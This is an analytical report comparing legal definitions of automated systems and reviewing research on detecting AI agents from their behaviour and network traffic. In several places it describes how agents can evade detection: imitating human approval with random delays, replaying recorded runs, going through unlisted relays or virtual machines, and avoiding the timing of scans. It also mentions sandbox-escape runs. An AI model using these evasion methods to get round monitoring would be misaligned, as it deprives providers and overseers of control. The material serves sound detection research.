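Under Microsoft's licensing guidance, an attended bot works "concurrently with the person on the same workstation/s" and "is triggered by explicit actions of that person". Any other bot is unattended. Job D would be unattended even though the engineer approves every command, because cron starts it and she is at home. The guidance gives an overnight backup as an example of an unattended bot, so the definition does not separate agents from scripts either.

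Microsoft's *M365 Unattended Brief* (2020) has the same definition of an unattended bot as its later guide (Microsoft, 2026). Customers had a reason to test that definition because the price difference was large. Microsoft's *Licensing Power Automate* (2020) lists $40 a month for a user with an attended robot and another $150 a month for each unattended robot.

Microsoft can enforce the distinction in Power Automate, its automation product, because its software starts each run. Microsoft gives attended rights to a user and unattended rights to a machine. An attended robot works in a session the user has already opened, while an unattended robot signs in on the user's behalf, does its work and signs out. UiPath also ties unattended licences to machines, and the number of licences on a machine limits how many unattended jobs it can run at once.

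Classifying a run as attended doesn't establish that anyone is paying attention to it. Microsoft describes an attended run as one with human supervision, yet it offers an attended mode in which the robot works in a separate window while the user does something else. UiPath's *According to License*, which describes an older version of its product, says that attended robots cannot run under a locked screen, so someone has to unlock the computer but doesn't have to stay in the room.

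Enforcement is also weaker when the bot comes from another company. In one of Microsoft's examples, ten employees each set up another company's bot to send Excel reports from their desktops at midnight. The employer needs ten unattended licences but has to work that out itself.

### Algorithmic trading in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has a broad category for automated trading and a narrower one for very fast trading. The broad category, algorithmic trading, covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a system meets that condition if it makes decisions at any stage of creating or executing an order "according to pre-determined parameters". A ten-line script that sells a share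 when its price falls below €10 would qualify.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, treats an order as algorithmic trading even if a trader must authorise it before the software sends it, because the algorithm has still determined part of the order. By the same reasoning, job D would belong with job C, because the model has still written the command. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the category, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either, and job B's emailed summary is the nearest equivalent.

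A trading firm classifies itself and notifies its national regulator. Exchanges must also be able to identify algorithmic orders from flags their members attach. ESMA (2021) counted 246 notifications to the regulators of firms' home countries and 911 to the regulators of the markets where they traded, since one firm may trade in several countries. The category is now so broad that ESMA's 2026 briefing describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. That breadth is tolerable in trading because most of the firms were already regulated, but a cloud category that covered almost every automated job would be little help in finding agents.

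High-frequency trading is the narrower category. It requires equipment that reduces delays, such as a server housed at the exchange, and a system that determines orders without human intervention in each one. It also requires a high rate of messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations. The Commission set two thresholds, and a firm needs to reach only one of them:

- an average of at least 2 messages per second in any single financial instrument on a trading venue
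- an average of at least 4 messages per second across all instruments on that venue.

A rate of 2 messages per second adds up to 61,200 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours. The count covers only liquid instruments, and generally only trading with the firm's own money. The venue measures the rate, and firms can ask it for monthly estimates covering the preceding 12 months.

Earlier research showed that the share of trading classed as high-frequency depends heavily on the test used. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 stocks from nine EU countries. High-frequency traders accounted for 24 per cent of the value traded when firms were classified by their main business, and 43 per cent when they were classified by how quickly they changed or cancelled orders. Most of the gap came from investment banks,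 which trade at high speed alongside slower business. Classifying firms by main business missed the banks' fast trading, while the speed test probably included some of their slow trading. A cloud provider would face a similar choice between counting customers of known agent products and counting workloads that behave like agents.

Some tests are also easier to evade than others. One proposal would have classified a firm by the median lifetime of its orders. FIA (2015), a trade association for the futures industry, records the objection that a firm could easily raise its median by adding orders that stayed open longer. By contrast, a firm can stay below a message threshold only by sending fewer messages, which also reduces the load on the venue.

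ESMA left the thresholds for high-frequency trading unchanged after its 2021 consultation. About half of the respondents were broadly satisfied with the definition, while many others complained that it captured more firms than necessary. Their suggested changes sometimes contradicted each other. High-frequency trading made up about 60 per cent of the share trading ESMA measured for 2018 and 2019, so even this narrow category covered most of that trading.

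### The American autodialer

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call or text mobile phones. It defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers to be called, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A recipient can sue for $500 per call or text, and a court can triple that for a deliberate violation.

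Noah Duguid sued Facebook because it kept texting him about attempts to log in to an account he had never had. Facebook's system stored numbers and sent the messages automatically, but it did not generate the numbers at random or in sequence. A federal appeals court held that storing numbers and dialling them automatically was enough to make a system an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the equipment must also be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. It rejected the broader reading partly because that would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone, since any smartphone can store and dial numbers and send automatic replies while its owner is driving.

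Unlike the drafters of MiFID II, the Court also declined to base the definition on human intervention, preferring a test of the machine itself. It reasoned that every device needs some human intervention, if only from the person who programs it, and it did not want to decide "how much automation is too much".

Capacity is a poor test for general-purpose equipment. In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission interpreted the word to include functions that a device could gain through new software. A federal appeals court set that interpretation aside in 2018, because anyone can turn a smartphone into an autodialer by installing an app. The test would work even less well on a cloud service, where any server can run an agent. In *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions* (2022), another appeals court moved towards a test of actual use, holding that a call violates this part of the law only if the caller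 uses the equipment's ability to generate random or sequential numbers.

The narrow definition gave businesses more certainty but covers less of what people complain about. A company that texts a stored list of customers generally falls outside it, however many messages it sends. Separate restrictions on recorded voices still apply. Florida adopted a broader definition in 2021, covering automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. After many lawsuits, the state changed "or" to "and" in 2023.

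Nobody can apply the federal test from outside, because the recipient of a text cannot tell whether a number generator was involved. The parties end up arguing in court about the sender's equipment.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" when those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan does. The organisation making the decision first judges whether Article 22 applies, but regulators or courts may later disagree.

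European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee merely click "confirm", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023 dealt with a different gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score and received only general information about how the scoring worked. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise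 SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, could deny making any decision, and the lender could say that a person had made it.

This approach could put job D in the same category as job C, because if the engineer accepts whatever the model proposes, the model is in effect making the decisions. The draft definition in the previous section requires only that she see and accept each command, whereas a meaningful-review test would also require her to understand it and be able to refuse it.

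Such a test is harder to evade but requires much more evidence. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic. The court could reach that finding because it could demand an explanation of who had done what. Even a record of every review may not show whether the reviews were meaningful. An engineer who accepts 998 of 1,000 commands may be approving them without reading them, or may be checking each one and finding that the model is almost always right.

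The UK has kept the idea and made it explicit in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This makes the rule's aim clearer, but somebody still has to decide what counts as meaningful in each case.

### Anthropic's limit on outside agent tools

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to power other companies' agent tools, such as OpenClaw. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, customers could still use Claude in these tools if they paid for what they used, through either the API or "extra usage". Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

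Agents running unattended were a large part of the problem. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* describes an agent that handles email and meetings overnight and uses more computing in that time than most users need in a month. If the user paid a flat $20 a month, Anthropic would bear the cost.

Yet the rule depends on which program sends the request and how the customer pays, not on whether anyone is present. A subscriber who approved every step in OpenClaw lost the flat rate, while one who left Anthropic's own software to work alone was unaffected by the announcement. The program and the payment method are easier for Anthropic to check than whether a person is present. Anthropic issues the subscription logins and the API keys, so it knows which one a request uses. Identifying the program is less certain, because one program can imitate another.

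Axios reports that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, shared workarounds after the rule change, and that some users considered running models on their own machines. Anthropic had also limited usage, including with five-hour session caps at busy times. Usage caps control the same cost without the need to identify any software, but they also restrict people who use Claude heavily by hand.

### What each line depends on

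The table lists the two trading categories separately because they work differently. Its last column shows whether an activity leaves the category if a person approves each action.

| Rule | Basis of the line | Who classifies | What can be measured from outside | Does approval of each action matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot licences | Actual use: how a run starts and where the person is | The customer, with checks by the vendor's software | The type of login, if the vendor's software starts the run | No, the person must also start the run |
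| EU algorithmic trading | Technique: a computer determines part of an order | The trading firm, under supervision | Flags that the firm adds to its orders | No |
| EU high-frequency trading | Technique and measured rate | The firm, with figures from the venue | Messages per second | Yes |
| US autodialer | Capacity of the equipment | The caller, then the courts | Almost nothing | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | Degree of human involvement | The organisation that decides, then regulators and courts | Almost nothing | Yes, if the review is meaningful |
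| Anthropic's subscriptions | Client software and payment route | Anthropic | The payment route, and usually the software | No |

The measurable definitions of automation all belong to systems with a gatekeeper. Microsoft's software starts the robot, the exchange receives the order, and Anthropic's servers answer the request. Each gatekeeper measures something it already handles, and none measures human attention. Article 22 comes closest to addressing whether a person is really in charge, but applying it may take a court case.

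These rules also define "unattended" in more detail than "agent". Trading law explicitly includes software that follows fixed parameters, and Microsoft's guidance describes robots that typically follow "if/then" rules. Article 22 covers a simple formula as well as a neural network. Only Anthropic's rule is aimed at agents, and it identifies them by product. So these definitions provide no tested wording for distinguishing job A from job C.

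### A message-rate rule for cloud agents

The rules on high-frequency trading are the most attractive model for a cloud rule because they use a numerical threshold instead of requiring an argument about human involvement. The obvious equivalent of a trading message is a request to a model API. Suppose a rule covered every workload that averages at least 2 such requests per minute.

In this example, job C sends a request every 10 seconds and repairs the server in 4 minutes. Job D does the same work, but the engineer takes 30 seconds to approve each command, so its requests come 40 seconds apart. The ticket-sorting program from earlier runs all day and sends 3 requests a minute.

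| Workload | Requests per day | Average per minute over 24 hours | Average per minute while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job C: unattended repair | 24 | 0.017 | 6 |
| Job D: repair with approval | 24 | 0.017 | 1.5 |
| Ticket sorter | 4,320 | 3 | 3 |

If the rule used the daily average, it would cover only the ticket sorter, which is not an agent under the draft definition. A threshold low enough to include job C would also include job D and any ordinary program that sends 24 requests a day. A long-term average describes trading firms fairly well because they are active throughout the trading day, but an agent may work for four minutes and then do nothing until the next night.

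If the rule counted only the time while a job is running, it would cover job C and exclude job D, as intended. But it would still cover the ticket sorter, and it would miss job C on a night when each command took 30 seconds longer, because the requests would then come as slowly as job D's. A high rate can show that nobody approved each step, since no engineer can read and accept a command every second for an hour, but a low rate does not show that anybody did. The rate also does not show whether the model was choosing actions.

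The provider would also struggle to count the requests. An order takes effect only when the venue receives it in its own format from a member it knows. But a program can send many model requests through one encrypted connection, so a provider that rents out the server could only estimate their number from bursts of data. Even an exact count of requests would not show how many decisions were made, because one reply can contain several tool calls or none.

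The company that serves the model is more like the exchange. It receives every request to its own models and could send customers monthly figures, as trading venues do. It would not see requests to other companies' models or any approvals on the operator's side.

Activity is also easier to attribute in trading. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. EU law excludes those clients' messages from the broker's message rate, so one busy client doesn't cause the broker to be classed as a high-frequency trader. A server provider cannot separate the requests that a company gateway merges, so twenty programs that each send few requests could look like one very active agent.

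Even with an accurate count, the threshold would measure the wrong thing for most of the harms people worry about from agents. EU regulators worry that trading algorithms will overload trading systems or send duplicate and mistaken orders, and the number of messages is directly relevant to those risks. A rate limit also suits Anthropic's problem well, because requests to a model cost money and use the provider's capacity. But it does little to protect job C's owner, since a single reply from the model can contain the command that deletes the database.

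## Whether signals separate agents from scripts that behave alike

Counting requests cannot separate job C from a ticket sorter that calls a model at the same pace. Canale and Soulis show that no detector based only on behaviour can separate programs that behave alike, and they measured the effect of this limit on two simple rules. Their own tool does better because it also checks which remote service a program contacts. It is less clear that this check would help a hosting provider, which has to tell agents from other programs that contact the same service.

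### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis divide everything a detector can observe about a program into behaviour signals and identity signals. Behaviour signals are the processes the program starts, the files it touches, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Identity signals are identifiers such as the name of a product or software publisher, or the host name or address range at the other end of a connection. The names of general-purpose tools such as python.exe count as behaviour because they show what kind of process is running, not which product.

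In their notation, the observable traces of a program p are the pair

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β(p) stands for its behaviour signals and ι(p) for its identity signals. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only behaviour is a function f of β, and a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so f(β(a)) = f(β(b)). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin. A detector that outputs a probability has the same problem, because it must give both programs the same one.

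Scripts that behave like agents are easy to make. For example, an agent might keep a connection to a model API open and pass commands to a shell. Replacing the model API with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, produces an ordinary automation script with the same processes and connection pattern.

Canale and Soulis call the argument trivial and note that it is limited, because real agents and real automation may differ in features that simple rules ignore, such as the streaming of a model's reply or the short gap before the next command. These features are also behaviour, so a detector could use them without looking at any names. Whether two programs look alike to a detector therefore depends on how much it measures. Thousands of programs open an encrypted connection and start a shell, but far fewer start the shell a fraction of a second after a streamed reply.

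When agents and scripts behave similarly but not identically, a detector can separate them only partly. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents and 30 of 100 scripts open a connection and then start a shell. A detector that flags programs based only on this pattern has a recall (the share of agents it catches) of 80 per cent and a false positive rate (the share of non-agents it flags) of 30 per cent. Improving one figure without worsening the other requires measuring something else.

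### Testing four detectors on one laptop

Canale and Soulis ran their experiment on a Windows 11 laptop. They started one test program at a time, waited eight seconds, watched it for 24 seconds and stopped it. They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

Twelve of the programs were synthetic agents, written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. A typical agent contacted a real model API every five seconds and each time sent a harmless command to a shell it kept open. Others used a relay, a model server on the same machine, a tool server or an automated browser. One ran under a changed file name, and another closed its connection between calls.

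Three more programs were "AI components", which use or support AI but are not agents. One loaded a module with a name like that of software for running models, one was a standalone tool server, and one contacted a model API but had no tools.

The remaining nine were benign workloads. Three were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' own scripts against the JavaScript package registry, PyPI and Microsoft Graph, an ordinary business API. Five were everyday programming tasks, such as installing a package with npm, copying a code repository and building a program. The ninth repeatedly ran the version-control tool git after inheriting a setting that named a model service.

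The test compared four detectors. The first looked only for the file names of known AI products. The second, a narrow behavioural rule, flagged any interpreter (a program such as Python that runs scripts) that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The third, a broad version, applied the same rule to any program. The fourth was Agent Detector, the paper's own tool, which combines behaviour with the identity of the remote service and some configuration settings.

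The table gives the results with an ordinary user's rights. A program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs. Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
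| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as they had to if they flagged the matching agents. The fourth false alarm, the npm installation, is more informative because nobody built it to fool the rules. It downloads a package over an encrypted connection and runs the package's install script through a shell. The broad rule also flagged two programs that happened to be running on the laptop, the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed the agent that used a local model and the one that drove a browser instead of a shell.

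The precision figures depend on how many twins the test contained. If Canale and Soulis had included twelve twins instead of three, the narrow rule would have flagged 13 benign programs, and its precision would have fallen to 0.41. For the same reason, the figures don't estimate how the rules would perform on a real company's computers.

### Why the perfect score flatters the tool

The three detectors that caught anything have overlapping confidence intervals, so the test cannot rank them. Agent Detector raised no false alarms on the nine benign programs, but by the same statistical method, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 34 per cent. Even that limit assumes the nine programs were a random sample, which they weren't.

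Canale and Soulis give three reasons why their figures overstate the tool's performance. It caught two of the twelve agents in only three runs out of five. They had also corrected the tool after it failed on some of the same programs. An early version flagged the git loop as an agent, and the next version missed every agent whose model provider uses a shared content-delivery network. The results on those programs therefore show that the corrections work, but not how the tool handles new cases. Finally, the tool always scanned within seconds of an agent's start, when the evidence was fresh.

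With an administrator's rights, the tool caught 11 of the 12 agents, for a recall of 0.92 (0.62–1.00). In all five of those runs, it missed the agent that closed its connection between calls. It did so because of timing rather than a lack of access. The agent and the scans both ran on regular schedules, and the last scan kept running just after the connection had closed.

Canale and Soulis measured that effect properly by running the intermittent agent for about seven minutes and scanning at 40 random moments. The agent called the API every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 scans, or 38 per cent (23–54). Only four scans found both the connection and one of the agent's short-lived shells.

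The tool is also limited because it identifies services on shared addresses by searching the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of recent name lookups. An agent that keeps one connection open never repeats the lookup, so the entry expires while the agent is still working. In three rounds with four such agents, no scan could identify the service after 295 seconds. The tool could identify OpenAI's API for 55 seconds in one round, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss a long-running agent of this kind. The problem does not affect providers with their own address range, such as Anthropic.

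The tool also missed three kinds of agent outright:

- agents that reach their model through an unlisted relay
- agents that finish before a scan begins
- agents inside a virtual machine on the laptop.

Some of these limits would not apply to a cloud provider. A provider that records name lookups and connections as they happen would still have the service's name after the cache entry expires, and would have a record of an agent that ran for only five seconds. But a provider renting out a bare server would also be outside the virtual machine, so it could apply only the half of the tool's main rule that concerns the connection.

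### Ordinary programs that call a model

None of the nine benign workloads contacted a model, so a much cruder rule that flags every connection to a known model service would have caught ten of the twelve agents without flagging any benign workload. It would have missed only the agents that used a local model and an unlisted relay. The experiment shows that identity signals can separate programs that use a model from programs that don't, but not that they separate job C from job B.

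The test component most like job B contacted a model API without any tools. Agent Detector flagged it and the other two components in every run. Canale and Soulis left all three out of their precision figure because a company looking for unapproved AI wants to know about them. A provider with duties only toward agents would count them as false alarms, which lowers the tool's precision from 1.00 to 0.80.

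A stricter test counts only the tool's "probable agent" finding, which requires a shell as well as a model. None of the components triggered it, so those false alarms disappear. However, the test also misses the agent that drove a browser and the intermittent agent, so recall falls to 10 of 12, or 0.83.

Even this finding doesn't show whether a model chose the commands, and in the experiment no model did. Canale and Soulis gave the synthetic agents invalid access keys to avoid costs and real model calls. The model services rejected the requests, and the scripts ran harmless commands that the researchers had written in advance. This was a reasonable way to reproduce the traces an agent leaves on a laptop. But none of the twelve programs would be an agent under the draft definition given earlier, because no model output determined what they did. They were closer to job B than to job C, and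 the tool achieved its perfect recall by flagging them.

The twin argument also applies to identity signals. Someone could record one night of job C and write a script that replays it. The script sends the same requests to the same model at the same times, ignores the replies and runs the recorded commands. Its behaviour and identity signals match job C's, so a detector limited to those signals cannot tell the two apart.

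Nobody is likely to run that exact script, but ordinary programs come close to it. A maintenance script might ask a model to summarise the log each night and then restart the server through a shell, whatever the summary contains. Telling this script from job C requires evidence that the model's reply affected the command. That evidence could come from the program's code, the text of the exchange, or tracing inside the operating system, such as Bao and colleagues built into AgentLoupe. A provider that rents out a bare server has none of these.

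### Agents with a person approving each step

The experiment did not include anything like job D. All the synthetic agents ran without a person, so the results can't show whether approval leaves a recognisable trace.

An operator could also make job C behave like job D by programming it to wait between 20 and 60 seconds before each command and to report what it has done through the messaging service that job D's engineer uses.

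People may still respond in ways that a simple random delay does not imitate. They probably take longer to answer when a command is unfamiliar, and longer still at 02:00. A researcher could test this by recording real approvals over several weeks and comparing their timing with that of automatic ones. Even a reliable pattern would show only that a person had answered, which they could do without reading the command.

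### Browsing agents compared with people

On websites, behaviour alone can separate agents from people almost perfectly. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movement while visitors tried to book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern, made 1,000 attempts each, and 56 students made 546 in total.

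The researchers trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the records and tested it on the rest. It reached an F1 score of 0.9994 using only behaviour. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while people's moved across the screen. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields without pressing any keys. Manus, an agent that did type, averaged 1.39 milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

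The classifier did much worse on a task it had not seen in training, with F1 scores between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding details of the browser and the computer raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. The students were also a narrow sample of internet users. Even so, the method worked without cooperation from the agents. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free bot controls, the controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

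These results don't contradict the twin argument, because the classifier could only choose among the seven agents and a human. Wang and colleagues did not test scripted bots, so they did not measure whether typing or scrolling reveals that a model is choosing the steps.

Some of Wang and colleagues' own findings suggest that their classifier may have learned to recognise automation software rather than agents. Skyvern's source code makes it insert most of a long text at once and type only the last 20 characters, at ten-millisecond intervals. Skyvern also relies on Playwright, a common library for automating browsers, and Wang and colleagues think Playwright's default settings explain why Skyvern's pages jump instead of scrolling smoothly. A fixed script written with Playwright would probably jump in the same way.

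Like Cloudflare's Precursor, this method relies on signals from inside the web page, which most hosting providers cannot collect. A company that rents out remote browsers could collect them, but its customers may run both agents and fixed scripts in the same browsers. It would then need to tell the two apart, which the study did not test.

### Encrypted traffic from agents

A hosting provider can observe the packets that travel between a server and a model. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much those packets reveal. They ran agents on cloud servers 3,114 times across 20 tasks and recorded both the traffic and a log of each agent's steps. They gave 13 existing classifiers only packet headers and features such as size, direction and timing. They masked the addresses to remove the most obvious identity signals.

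The classifiers assigned each run to one of five kinds of task and were right between 43.1 and 72.7 per cent of the time. Individual steps were harder to identify. Eight of the classifiers sorted short stretches of traffic into 47 kinds of action, such as searching the web or writing code, and were right between 35.5 and 46.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time, so the traffic contains information about what an agent is doing, but not enough to follow its work reliably.

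Accuracy can also be misleading when most runs are harmless. All 13 classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labelling every run harmless would have scored 90.4 per cent. Seven of the classifiers caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Four of them found nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve visible scanning, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Those runs looked like ordinary programming to an outside observer.

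The dataset also indicates roughly how much agents use the network. The averages in the table are the totals that Li and colleagues report, divided by the number of runs. A flow is one two-way exchange between a pair of network addresses and ports.

| Kind of task | Runs | Flows per run | Traffic per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing code and similar work | 516 | 40 | 65 MB |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 88 | 16 MB |
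| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 50 | 10 MB |
| Operating applications | 315 | 219 | 47 MB |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 132 | 74 MB |
| All tasks | 3,114 | 89 | 33 MB |

The averages differ more than sevenfold in traffic and more than fivefold in flows, so agents have no typical level of network use that a provider could look for. The amounts are not unusual either, since a software build can easily download 74 MB and a crawler can open 219 connections in a few minutes. The figures cover only network traffic, not processor or memory use.

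Every run in the dataset came from an agent. The classifiers could distinguish one kind of agent activity from another, but Li and colleagues did not test whether they could distinguish agents from ordinary programs. Each run also had its own isolated network, which kept its traffic separate. On a rented server, the agent's packets would be mixed with those of every other program on the machine.

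### Recognising a model from its replies

A model's traffic is distinctive partly because the server sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet still depends on their length, and the gaps between packets depend on how fast the model runs.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to tell models apart. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times per prompt, and trained a classifier on packet sizes, directions and timing. It correctly identified the model behind 97.7 per cent of replies, averaged across the ten models (balanced accuracy).

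They also recorded small teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, in either 2,838 or 3,970 runs (the paper gives both counts). A classifier given only one agent's traffic identified the team's task with 66.5 or 78 per cent accuracy, depending on how the agents were organised, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Given all the traffic, it was about 83 per cent accurate when the training and test runs used the same organisation, but only 52 per cent accurate when trained on one form of organisation and tested on the other. A provider would face much greater variety, because each customer can organise its agents differently.

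The method could help detect some agents that Agent Detector misses because they reach the model through an unlisted relay. The relay hides the name of the model service, but if it passes the reply on piece by piece, the stream may still show that a model is producing it. But Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer already had examples of every candidate model and that each recording contained a single interaction. They ran the models themselves and compared them only with one another, so their figures don't show how often a live transcript or other steady stream of text would be mistaken for a model's output.

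Recognising a model would not distinguish job B from job C either, because both receive its replies. An operator can also usually have a model API send the whole reply at once, which removes much of the pattern.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the traffic between a user and an agent. They identified which agent had produced a given recording of that traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 according to Canale and Soulis. The method only works when a user is exchanging messages with the agent, so it would have no traffic to analyse while job C repairs a server at night.

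All these methods reduce customers' privacy. Using only the packets of a reply, Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of six types of prompt, such as mathematics or programming, had produced it in 67.4 per cent of tests. Canale and Soulis object that such analysis comes too close to the content that a monitoring tool should leave alone. A provider that promised never to read its customers' data could literally keep that promise and still learn what kinds of work they give to a model.

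### A test for hosting providers

Canale and Soulis compared imitation agents mainly with software that does not use a model. Wang and colleagues compared real agents with people, and the traffic studies compared models or agents with one another. A provider needs to know how well a detector separates working agents from ordinary programs that call the same models.

Such a test could run job B, job C and the ticket sorter on identical servers with valid keys for the same model. It should also run job D with a real engineer, a version of job C with automatic delays, and a replay of job C that ignores the model's replies. Each program should run on nights with and without a fault in the log. The testers would give the detector only the data a provider has at a particular level of service, such as connections and name lookups for a virtual machine.

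Someone other than the detector's developers should choose the ordinary programs and keep them secret until the detector is final. That would avoid the problem Canale and Soulis had with programs they had already used to correct their tool. The test would also have to be much larger. It would need about 370 programs, with no false alarms, to show at Canale and Soulis's confidence level that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary programs.

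## Error rates at cloud scale and the duties they allow

A detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of ordinary programs can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Ordinary workloads probably far outnumber agents on a large cloud service, so 1 per cent of them may outnumber all the agents. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the provider does next. A wrongly flagged customer loses a few minutes if the provider sends a question, but may lose a night's sales if the provider switches off the server.

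### False flags among a million workloads

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider hosts 1,000,000 workloads, that 1 per cent of them are agents, and that its detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 agents, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 other workloads. Precision is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 48 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent leaves 990 false flags and raises precision to 90 per cent.

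If p is the share of workloads that are agents, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this formula to three illustrative shares, keeping recall at 90 per cent.

| Share of agents | Correct flags | False flags at a 1% rate | Precision | False flags at a 0.1% rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 999 | 47% |
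| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 990 | 90% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 900 | 99% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. Even if the detector caught all 10,000 agents in the middle row, a 1 per cent false positive rate would limit it to 50 per cent.

An average false positive rate can also hide poor performance on the difficult cases. Suppose that all 10,000 agents and 40,000 ordinary programs like job B contact a model API. A detector can dismiss the other 950,000 workloads because they never do. All 9,900 false flags would then fall on those 40,000 ordinary programs, so the detector would wrongly flag about one in four of them. A vendor could still truthfully advertise a 1 per cent rate if it tested mostly on workloads that never contact a model, such as backups.

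Repeated checks increase the number of workloads wrongly flagged. If a detector ran every night with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and each night's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 31 per cent of ordinary workloads at least once a year. In practice it would often flag the same programs again, so the real figure would be lower. A provider choosing a detector should still estimate how many customers it would wrongly flag over a year.

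### How much testing a low rate needs

Agent Detector, the tool that Canale and Soulis built, raised no false alarms on nine benign workloads, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 34 per cent. That figure is the upper limit of a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end. If the false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the upper limit is the rate at which (1 − f)⁹ equals 0.025. On the illustrative cloud, a rate that high would produce roughly 333,000 false flags and a precision below 3 per cent.

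To support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need to run the detector on about 3,000 benign workloads without an error. That figure uses a one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit, and a two-sided limit would raise it to about 3,700. If the detector made one error, the one-sided figure would rise to about 4,700.

The workloads also have to differ from one another, since 3,000 copies of one backup script would count as a single test. Someone has to confirm that each workload is ordinary, which usually means reading its code. A provider would need its customers' permission to read the code, and customers who agree may run simpler or better documented programs than those who refuse.

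### The unknown share of agents

The 1 per cent in the example is an assumption, because there appears to be no published measurement of the share of cloud workloads that are agents. The available figures measure other things. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 per cent of developers had installed at least one MCP server. They also report that GitHub's coding agent created more than a million pull requests, or proposed code changes, in its first five months. That agent works in a cloud environment, so agents clearly run on cloud machines in large numbers. But the number of pull requests doesn't show how many workloads produced them or how many other workloads were running at the time.

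The share may also change quickly. Canale and Soulis argue that agents could multiply because some of the tools agents create are also agents, but they know of no measurement of how fast this happens.

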